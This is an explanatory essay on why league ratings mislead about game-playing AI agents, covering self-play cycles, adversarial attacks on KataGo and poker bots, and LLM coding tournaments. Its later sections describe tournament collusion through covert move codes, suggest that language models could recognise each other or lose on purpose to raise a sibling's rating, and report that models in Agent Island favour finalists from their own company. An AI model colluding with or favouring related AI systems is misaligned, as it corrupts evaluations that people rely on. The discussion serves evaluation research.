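Ratings based only on matches between neighbouring versions can hide the circle. Suppose each version plays its favourite move 81% of the time and the other two 9.5% each. It then scores about 76% against its predecessor, a gap of 200 Elo points. Adding up the gaps places version 4 at 600 points above version 1, with a predicted score of 97% against it, even though the two versions play identically.

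Few games are as circular as this, and self-play made AlphaZero superhuman at chess and Go. But a milder form of the problem is common. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that self-play agents may forget how to play well against earlier versions of themselves.

### Swapping training partners

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) directly measured overfitting to a training partner. They trained two agents together in a simple video game and did this several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. The new partner was on average as good as the old one, since both had trained under the same conditions, so any drop in score had to come from the agents' unfamiliarity with each other. The researchers call this effect joint-policy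 correlation.

In laser tag, an agent gets a point each time it tags the other. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both get a point when both reach their destinations. The scores below are the two agents' combined points, averaged over 100 episodes for each pair.

| Game | Trained together | Swapped partners | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
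| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The paper reports a loss of 62.5% for the middle map, which does not match its averages. The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents could see less of what was going on. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss because those games require little coordination.

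Combined points would not work as a measure in chess or poker because the total is the same whoever plays. Researchers have to use outside opponents in those games.

### Remedies from 2017 to 2019

The oldest remedy is to train against all past versions instead of only the latest, a method known as fictitious self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, version 2 still answers rock with paper. Version 3 then faces rock half the time and paper half the time, so its best response is paper again, which scores 75%. Later versions eventually switch to scissors, but each switch takes longer than the last, and over time the collection of versions approaches one-third of each move. The collection as a whole becomes hard to beat, although each single version still plays one predictable move.

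Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues propose, lets the trainer choose how often each past version appears. It works as follows:

1. Start with a player that moves at random.
2. Have all the players collected so far play one another, and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture of opponents.
4. Train a new player to score as well as possible against that mixture.
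5. Add the new player to the collection and return to step 2.

If step 3 puts all the weight on the newest player, the circle returns. Equal weights give fictitious self-play. The weights can also come from a Nash equilibrium of the table, but this may give some past players no weight, and the new player then never learns to deal with them. The researchers therefore gave every past player a minimum weight.

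With a faster version of PSRO that trains ten levels of players in parallel, the losses in laser tag fell to 6%, 13% and 15% on the three maps. Most of the benefit came from the early levels; on the largest map, the loss was 25% with three levels and 16% with five. These figures are for agents that pick one of their levels at random according to the final mixture. Using only the top level raised the loss to 15% on the smallest map and 27% on the middle one, but lowered it to 12% on the largest.

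In a small version of poker, PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents than a form of fictitious self-play did, but fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable, meaning it lost less to an opponent playing the best response to it. Doing well against known opponents and being hard to exploit are therefore partly separate goals.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents that played each other. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe three kinds of agent, all of which began by imitating human games. Main agents learn to beat every opponent. Main exploiters play only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The league regularly saves frozen copies of its agents as opponents,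 and almost 900 had accumulated after 44 days.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, with harder opponents appearing more often. The remaining 15% went to past versions they could no longer beat and to old exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues set the chance of meeting a past player in proportion to

(1 − win rate against that player)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, an agent that beats three past players 90%, 70% and 20% of the time would play 8%, 25% and 67% of these games against them. An average over all past players, by contrast, can hide a rare strategy that beats the agent every time.

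The researchers ran smaller experiments, on one map with one pairing of StarCraft's three races, to see what each part contributes. The last column below shows the agent's win rate, averaged over training, against whichever past version it did worst against.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
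| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat its earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but slowed learning, and a mixture of the two avoided both problems. The mixture's agent was rated only 21 Elo points above the pure self-play agent, which corresponds to an expected score of 53% in a match between them. The ratings alone would hardly have revealed that the pure self-play agent was losing to its own past versions.

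Exploiters affected the ratings more. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A separate measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

The researchers also trained some agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these held-out opponents as training went on. AlphaStar also played anonymously on the game's public online service and finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games don't directly measure how it would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. AlphaStar probably had weaknesses that its own league missed. In a follow-up, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, other researchers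 gave each exploiter a specific goal, and these exploiters found weaknesses much more effectively than AlphaStar's.

### Language models that play themselves

Those agents were networks built for one game. More recent work trains language models with self-play, usually to improve their reasoning rather than their game play.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models by having them play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. They also report that models trained against fixed opponents learned to exploit those opponents' unchanging strategies, while models trained by self-play kept improving. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore cause overfitting too.

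*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new games and expanded them, together with the three from SPIRAL, into 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model playing against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Training on its own self-play then added 2.4 points. The same amount of imitation with only the three original games gave 60.6%, and training on ordinary reasoning examples from the larger model gave 60.8%. The variety of games therefore accounted for about two of the 17 points gained from imitation.

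Neither result is much evidence about whether the models went in circles during training. Both projects train a model against its current self, the setup most prone to this problem, but a model could go in circles at poker while picking up reasoning habits that help with mathematics. The benchmarks are also fixed question sets, so they have the weaknesses that tournaments are supposed to avoid.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the PSRO idea to language models more directly by having them write strategies as code. Two other projects in which language models write the game-playing programs allow a closer look at overfitting to opponents.

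### Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Code and data are stored in the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's next instruction with one that stops it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

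*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and Sakana AI, used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. A search program tested each new warrior in battle. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, it kept the best warrior for each style of play, defined by how much memory a warrior used and how many parallel processes it started.

The first experiment ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. Counting the group's best results makes the method look strong, even though each evolved warrior had mostly learned to beat its own target.

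In the second experiment, the search ran for many rounds, each producing a new champion that had to do well in battles with previous champions. The researchers started separate runs from 96 human-written warriors and varied how many past champions took part in the battles, from only the latest to the last ten. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors.

The champions grew more general over the rounds, beating or tying a rising share of the human warriors on average. One champion beat 80% of the human warriors and beat or tied 85%. The researchers chose it as an example of strong play, so it would probably do somewhat worse against new opponents.

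Training against ten past champions instead of one also reduced the number of three-player circles by 77%, but did not eliminate them. Performance against the human warriors improved even when each champion had trained only against the one before it, so circles and progress can occur together, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. The design may have helped, because every search started with all earlier champions. A run that trained against only the latest champion could still reuse code that had worked against older ones.

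The human warriors were not a perfectly held-out test set. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether they removed the starting warriors from it, but each run had trained on only one human warrior, so any overlap could affect at most one of its 317 results. GPT-4.1 mini may also have seen some of the human warriors in training, because they came from public code collections. Any such exposure doesn't seem to have helped much, since the warriors the model wrote at the first attempt beat only 1.7% of the human ones on average.

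Across the 96 runs, the champions' results against each human warrior became more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only in the averages. If it holds elsewhere, players trained separately in this way could end up with similar strengths and weaknesses, and a league of them would be a poor substitute for outside opponents.

### CATArena

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes studying the rivals part of the task, whereas the language model in Digital Red Queen edits one program at a time without seeing how the battles went. In CATArena, coding agents write programs that play Gomoku, Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge. In the first round, each agent gets the game's code and a sample player. After every round, it also gets all the entrants' programs and the match logs, and it may rewrite its own program. Each tournament has four rounds,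 and the researchers ran each one four times. One tournament had six simple agents built on different language models, and another had the best of those against four commercial products, such as Claude Code.

Fu and colleagues present the tournament as a test of learning ability. For their main measure, every program from every round plays all the others. An agent's learning score is

average over rounds 2 to 4 of (that round's average score − the first round's average score)

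Every opponent in this calculation comes from the same entrants. In the six-agent tournament, a fourth-round program faces 23 others. Eighteen of them date from earlier rounds, and only the five rivals from the fourth round are new.

The measure therefore can't distinguish learning the game from fitting to known rivals. Suppose the game were rock-paper-scissors, and all six agents played rock in the first round and paper in the next three. A rock program would average 11% and a paper program 63%. Every agent would get a learning score of 0.52, even though paper is no better than rock against a balanced field.

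Actual scores were lower. Under the standard rules, 23 of the 44 combinations of agent and game had a positive learning score, and the highest was 0.454. In chess, only two of the 11 entrants improved. Even when agents could see their rivals' code, they often made their programs worse. In a later version of the paper, Fu and colleagues say this happens because agents fail to tell good changes from bad ones and so throw away strong versions.

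Hold'em was the exception, with ten of 11 entrants improving. Much of that improvement probably came from imitation. When the researchers gave programs from consecutive rounds the same late-game situations, some pairs chose identical actions every time. In one log, Claude Code looked up each program's wins, found that Codex had 35 and its own program had 10, and read the top performers' code. Copying a stronger player can be a good way to learn, but it also fills the field with nearly identical programs.

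Some gains may have come from fixing errors. Gemini-CLI's first bridge program failed on 48% of its actions, and its later learning score in bridge was 0.254. Fixing such errors would help against any opponent, but the improvement would be little evidence of better strategy.

CATArena tests generalisation with new rules rather than new opponents. It compares an agent's first-round results in the ordinary game with those in a variant, such as chess with a shuffled back row. No agent has read a rival's code in the first round, so the comparison can't show whether what agents learn in later rounds generalises.

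The researchers could check this with programs they already have, because the six-agent tournament and the commercial one produced separate sets. If an agent's fourth-round program also beats the programs from the other tournament more often than its first-round program does, the agent has learned something that works against more than its known rivals.

### Testing against held-out opponents

The best-developed test of this kind is Melting Pot, a collection of simulations with two to 16 players for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test into a physical world, with its map, objects and rules, and a background population of other players. Developers can train their agents in the world however they like, but not with the background population. The agents meet those players for the first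 time in the test and cannot learn between episodes.

Because the world stays the same, unfamiliar rules can't explain a poor result. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the tests usually mix unfamiliar players with familiar ones from the agents' own population. The tests can therefore detect agents that cooperate or compete well only with players they already know.

A low score against background players is ambiguous, since those players may be stronger than the training partners or harder to work with. Lanctot and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping partners between identical training runs, but their test covers only the kinds of player that one training method produces. Using both tests would show how much of the drop in score comes from unfamiliarity and how much from harder opponents.

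Developers can also gradually overfit to held-out opponents, as they can to a benchmark. The organisers then have to replace the opponents or keep them private.

Language-model agents now have contests with a similar purpose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

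Standing leagues such as Game Arena also provide held-out opponents as a side effect, because a model cannot have practised against one that did not exist when its training ended. If a laboratory tuned a model to beat the rivals available at the time, that model should do worse against later entrants than against older models of the same strength. The published match records should allow this comparison for any model that stays in the league long enough, although new models may play similarly to older ones from the same companies.

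Even a good result would show only that a model plays well against the opponents that entered. Those opponents were built to play well in general, not to find one particular model's weaknesses.

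## How a league's best players lose to a purpose-built opponent

An opponent built to find one player's weaknesses may play badly against everybody else. In a league it would finish near the bottom, and organisers who invite only strong players would never invite it. A league can therefore leave out the opponents that would beat its leaders.

### Best response and exploitability

A player's exploitability is the amount it loses to its best response, the strategy that scores highest against it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and perfect play leads to an even result,

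exploitability(p) = max over all strategies q of u(q, p)

where u(q, p) is the average gain per game of a player using q against a player using p. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and everyone else has a positive number.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Half of the field's moves are scissors, a quarter rock and a quarter paper. Against that field, rock gains an average of 0.25 points a game, paper loses 0.25 and scissors breaks even, so the player gains 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10 points a game on average. A player who picks all three moves equally often averages 0, so the league would rank the first player higher.

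An opponent that always picks paper beats the first player 60% of the time and loses 20%, so it gains an average of 0.40 a game. No other strategy does better, so the first player's exploitability is 0.40. The uniform player's exploitability is 0, because every move wins against it as often as it loses. The paper player would lose an average of 0.25 a game against the field and finish below both the first player and the uniform player.

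A player's rating reflects its average results against the opponents that entered, while its exploitability is how much it would lose to the best response, the possible opponent that beats it by the most. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. The paper calculates exact best responses with linear programming, which is possible only in small enough games. In larger games, researchers build the strongest opponent they can and measure how much it wins. The true best response would win at least as much, so this result is a lower bound on exploitability, and the player may still be exploitable even if the opponent they build wins nothing.

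### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, like AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second network, the adversary, only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see its weights.

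The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and repeated the adversary's training.

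The second adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo plays. KataGo would form a large ring of stones, treat the ring as safe when it was in danger, and lose all of it at once. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

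Both adversaries lose to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues looked for this circle because an adversary that also beat amateurs might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and others, who trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

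A person can easily understand and avoid the ring, so a fix should have been possible. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing the ring, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. They then trained new adversaries against the defended networks.

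| Defended version | New adversary's method | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones under threat | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |

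The adversary in the first row needed 6% as much computing power as the KataGo version it beat, and the one in the third row needed less than 5%. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type of network could not represent rings properly. The new program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

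After nine rounds, the defended KataGo beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of the games. In a league of those eight, it would have looked nearly immune to the attack. However, it had overfitted to them, and a new adversary could beat it with a slightly different ring of stones. The defence did increase the computing power an attack needed. One new adversary needed about four times as much to succeed when KataGo searched 1,024 positions per move as when it searched 256.

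### Poker programs that lose more than folding would

KataGo's leading rivals could not show up its weakness, because none of them was looking for it. The same was true of the programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2016 the top three finished very close together in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and each of their matches was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.)

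Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much such programs could lose. They compared the programs with a player who folds every hand immediately. That player loses the big blind in half the hands and the small blind, which is half as large, in the others. The average loss is 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and no opponent can increase it.

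An exact best response was out of reach, since the game has more than 10^160 decision points, so they used a shortcut called local best response. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat all the two-card holdings the opponent could have as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, look up how often the program would take that action with each holding, and update the probabilities.
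3. For each available bet, calculate the chance that the opponent folds and the chance of winning if it does not, assuming that nobody bets again.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected gain, or fold if none is positive.

The method looks only one action ahead, but it plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on how much a program can lose. Each loss below is for whichever variant did best against that program.

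| Program | Loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |

Against this opponent, every program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. The main cause was that, to make the calculation manageable, the programs all grouped similar hands together and played each group the same way. An opponent that keeps track of the exact cards can exploit this, but rivals that also group hands would struggle to.

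Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet lost more to the local best response. Both losses are only lower bounds on how exploitable the programs are, so Act1 is not necessarily harder to exploit. Baby Tartanian8, which won the competition, was not tested. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

Another of their results shows that a failed attack does not prove a program is hard to beat. They tested a program that did not group hands but considered only a few bet sizes. When the local best response was limited to the same bet sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a full best response with the same limit would have won 90. When the local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403.

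### Average and worst case in repeated rock-paper-scissors

In Go and poker, researchers measured exploitability after the rankings were known. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) made exploitability part of the scoring. Each match has 1,000 throws, and a player's result is its wins minus its losses. The opponents are 43 programs from two competitions held around 2000, including some deliberately weak ones. Most of the good programs try to predict the opponent's next throw from earlier throws in the match.

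Each player is scored on its average result against all 43 programs and on its average loss to the program that beats it most heavily. The table lists six of the programs with their rank on each score. First place in the last column means the smallest loss.

| Program | Average result | Rank | Worst loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 3 | 112 | 17 |
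| Halbot | 212 | 4 | 176 | 18 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 8 | 530 | 35 |
| Shofar | 152 | 11 | 17 | 4 |
| Randbot | 0 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

RussRocker4 ranks eighth on average, ahead of Shofar, but another program in the field beats it by 530 throws in 1,000. Randbot throws at random, so no program can beat it in the long run (its worst loss of 1 is due to chance), but it can't beat any program either, even one that always plays rock. Greenberg does well on both average score and worst loss, so a player can exploit weak opponents without making itself much more vulnerable, at least to these rivals.

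A program can lose more heavily to an opponent from outside the field than to any within it. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program separately and recorded the best result. The programs' worst losses averaged 316 within the field and 420 against the trained agents. The researchers still use the within-field figure, which takes less computation, for most of their comparisons.

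Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, also competed without any training on the game. The model predicted the opponent's next throw from the match history, and the software then played the throw that beats it. The version with 7 billion parameters averaged 199 with a worst loss of 165, while the version with 70 billion averaged 201 with a worst loss of 46. A ranking by average result would barely separate the two, though the larger one was much harder for these opponents to exploit.

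Even 46 is far too low an estimate of the larger model's exploitability. The model always countered its single most likely prediction, so its throws contained no randomness. Anyone with a copy of the model could have fed it the same history, worked out its next throw and won all 1,000 throws.

The best learning agent trained against the 43 programs and a second agent of the same kind, which kept it from becoming too predictable. It averaged 258 with a worst loss of 11, just behind the two best hand-written programs. Agents trained only against the programs did less well against ones they hadn't seen. When the researchers held back ten programs from training, such an agent averaged 120 to 130 against those ten, compared with about 220 for one that trained and played against all 43.

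### Language models that write competing programs

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compares a league of language models with opponents from outside it. Each model writes a program that plays a game against other programs. After each round, the model gets the match logs and can revise its code before the next one. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each in six games, including poker, Core War and RobotRumble, in which teams of robots fight on a grid.

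Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the league with a rating of 1389 and also ranked first in RobotRumble. It then played against gigachad, the top-ranked human-written RobotRumble program with public code. Gigachad never changed, while Claude could revise its program after every round. Over ten tournaments, Claude lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 simulated games, which were split evenly at 250 per round.

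Gigachad's author wrote it to beat RobotRumble programs in general, and it beat Claude's by being much better, so the match doesn't measure exploitability as the Go attack did. It shows a different weakness of league ratings, which don't measure how far the leader is from good play. Claude's first place in RobotRumble meant only that the other seven models' programs were worse.

A later version of the paper replaces the single human opponent with a ladder of human-written programs. Yang and colleagues collected 264 programs for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble and ranked them by playing them against one another. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent, moving up if it wins at least three, including the last. Its score is the position of the strongest program it beats, so higher is better. The table compares three models' best results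 with their places in the league of eight.

| Model | Core War league | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble league | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1st | 205 | 1st | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6th | 233 | 7th | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8th | 260 | 5th | 57 |

The Core War ladder ranks the three models in the opposite order to their ratings. The ratings imply that Claude should win about 98% of its Core War tournaments against GPT-5 mini, which came last among the models, yet GPT-5 mini climbed 55 places higher on the ladder. Yang and colleagues describe the two rankings as broadly consistent across all the models they tested, but these three don't fit that pattern.

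The two formats reward different things. A climb ends at the first opponent that a model cannot beat, so one awkward program could have stopped Claude. A model also carries its code from one opponent to the next and may have far more rounds to improve it than in a league match. Luck is a less likely explanation, because no score changed by more than two places when the researchers repeated the climbs with a different harness.

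The ladder results also qualify the best-known claim in *CodeClash*, whose abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML says that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". That claim describes one model against one program, and GPT-5 mini got past the second-strongest RobotRumble program on the ladder. All of these models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

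### How likely a best response is in practice

One objection is that real opponents seldom play the best response to the agent they face. KataGo's adversary needed a frozen copy of its victim and an enormous number of practice games, and AlphaStar's exploiters also needed training. A customer's negotiating agent will mostly meet opponents that have no information about it.

CodeClash has some evidence for this view. In one experiment, three leading models could read their opponent's code from the previous round of Core War. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by about two percentage points. GPT-5 looked in only 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by about eight points. The models evidently gained little from having everything they needed to write a counter-strategy, though newer models may be better at using it.

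If opponents are like that, the average is more useful. A company choosing a negotiator by exploitability alone could end up with one like Randbot, which nobody can beat but earns nothing.

Many users run the same language model, which makes its weaknesses more worth finding. An opponent who finds one in a company's agent can use it against every other agent built on that model until the developer changes the weights. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, makes this point about models that share a predictable bias, and finds such a bias in six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

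The test is a simple game with hypothetical prizes. Two players each pick one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. In one version, the row player earns $80 if both pick the first, $20 if both pick the second and $10 otherwise. The column player earns $20 if the choices differ and $10 if they match. At the Nash equilibrium, the row player picks each action half the time, because with any other mixture one action would pay the column player more on average. Because of the $80 prize, the models picked the first action in 95% to 99.7% of cases when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people also picked it.

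The column player's best response is to pick the second action every time. Against a model that picks the first action 95% of the time, this earns the column player $19.50 on average, up from $15 at equilibrium. The model gets $10.50, down from $18.75. Foster also gave the models a random-number generator. This let them follow stated probabilities closely, but most remained exploitable because they still chose the wrong probabilities.

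An opponent can find this weakness from a record of the model's choices, without any training. Language models may themselves be good at using such records. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models beat simple, non-adaptive programs more often than people do, and attributes this to the models building a more complex picture of their opponent.

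In longer games, exploiting a model requires a trained opponent, but that opponent can be much smaller than its target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, in a game where both players can gain by cooperating. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to profit at the large one's expense. Training against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. The researchers set both targets to reason only briefly, so they may have been easier to exploit than usual.

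The same method failed against agents that the researchers had trained to respond somewhat like tit-for-tat. The small model learned to cooperate with them because cooperation scored best. Longer self-play can also help. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the average winnings of opponents trained against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 per round as Solly's training progressed. A better-trained opponent might have won more.

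Testing a large language model at poker with Lisý and Bowling's method would be very expensive. The method requires the model's response for every possible holding. If the test includes two bet sizes, a hand can take up to about 2,650 times as much computation as normal play. Game Arena's league spent between half and all of its $1.44 million on about three million hands of poker, or roughly 12 to 24 cents per model per hand. At that price, one test hand could cost $320 to $640, and a test of 1,000 hands could cost several hundred thousand dollars. A language model also returns a single action rather than a list of probabilities, so the tester would have to repeat each query many times.

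Training a small opponent to beat a model seems to take fewer resources than searching for situations the model handles badly, because the opponent only has to play ordinary games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a search method called MADRID, which needs no training and works with any type of agent. A league could attack each of its leading models with the same fixed budget and publish the largest loss next to the rating. It would also have to publish the budget, because a small loss may only mean that the attack was weak.

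## How entrants can raise a rating without playing better

A program can be built to beat one particular player or to lose to it. A few programs built to lose to a mediocre player can lift that player to the top of a league.

### The Southampton team

In 2004, two decades after Axelrod's tournaments, organisers held a new repeated prisoner's dilemma competition. They invited researchers to enter several programs each and added noise, a small chance that a program's move is switched to the opposite one. A team from Southampton won with programs designed "to collude, rather than compete with each other" (University of Southampton, 2004).

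The programs could communicate only through their moves. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how they recognised one another. Each program began every match with an agreed sequence of moves, and each team's leader had its own sequence. An ordinary member that recognised the leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member none. Two ordinary members cooperated with each other for 3 points each. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

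Noise could garble the sequence. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs that each send a three-move code both succeed only 53% of the time. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, which spread a message over more moves so that the receiver can repair mistakes. The 2004 entry's code took seven moves and could correct one error, which raises the figure to 72%. A later version took 15 moves and could correct three errors, which raises it to 89%.

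In the team's simulations with 18 outside programs, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round. Ordinary tit-for-tat, which treats outsiders almost the same way as the leader does, averaged 2.10 in the same field. A team of five won 96% of these tournaments, and a team of three won 86%.

The 2004 competition had no limit on entries. Rogers and colleagues write that they entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in total, and that their best leader scored 13% more than the strongest outsider. A press report from the time, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead gives 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries. The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. By then many other researchers had adopted the idea, and leaders or members of different teams took three of the top four places in the contest without noise. Southampton won the noisy contest again, by 5%.

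A limit of 20 is far too high if three programs are enough. Other researchers suggested repeating the tournament and removing the worst program each time, expecting the self-sacrificing helpers to go first. But with noise, the helpers score well because they can keep cooperating with each other when most programs can't. When Rogers and colleagues removed the program with the lowest total score so far, the success rate of a three-program team rose from 86% to 100%. Removing the lowest scorer of the latest round instead reduced the rate to 49%, but mainly because results depend more on luck in that format.

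Li, Hingston and Kendall offer a better remedy in *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*. They judge each strategy over many competitions with randomly chosen participants, so a leader would often have to play without its helpers. Allowing only one entry per institution is simpler, but two institutions could still collude.

The trick would also work in a league that records only wins, draws and losses. Suppose 40 models are equally strong, but ten of them deliberately lose every game to an eleventh. A Bradley-Terry fit would put that model about 89 points above the 29 models not involved. Unlike clones, which help a rival only if it already has an advantage over them, models that lose on purpose can help any entrant.

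Hiding the players' names makes collusion harder. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a tournament on 50 generated games, a model is told nothing about who its opponent is and keeps no memory of earlier deals. But the Southampton programs recognized each other without names, by an agreed opening, and language models could do the same. There seems to be no documented case of a company trying this with language models.

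### Votes for relatives in Agent Island

In Agent Island, the five eliminated players vote for the winner, so a helper wouldn't have to lose on purpose. Murphy checked whether models favour finalists from their own company, using games in which the two finalists came from different companies. The analysis counts each vote once for each finalist, so its 3,601 observations represent about 1,800 votes.

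Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for how popular each company's finalists were in general. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Only OpenAI's is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the order of the other three means little.

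A preference of this size can decide games. If the other four jurors vote at random with equal odds, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, and the fifth juror then decides the winner. Replacing an unrelated juror with one from OpenAI would therefore raise an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning by about six percentage points (0.157 × 0.375). A company with many models in the tournament will more often have jurors from the same company as its finalists, and 11 of the 49 models were OpenAI's.

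Murphy concedes that these results "call into question the model we use for scoring". That model, Plackett-Luce, gives each player a single strength regardless of who else is in the game, but a finalist's chances evidently depend on the other players.

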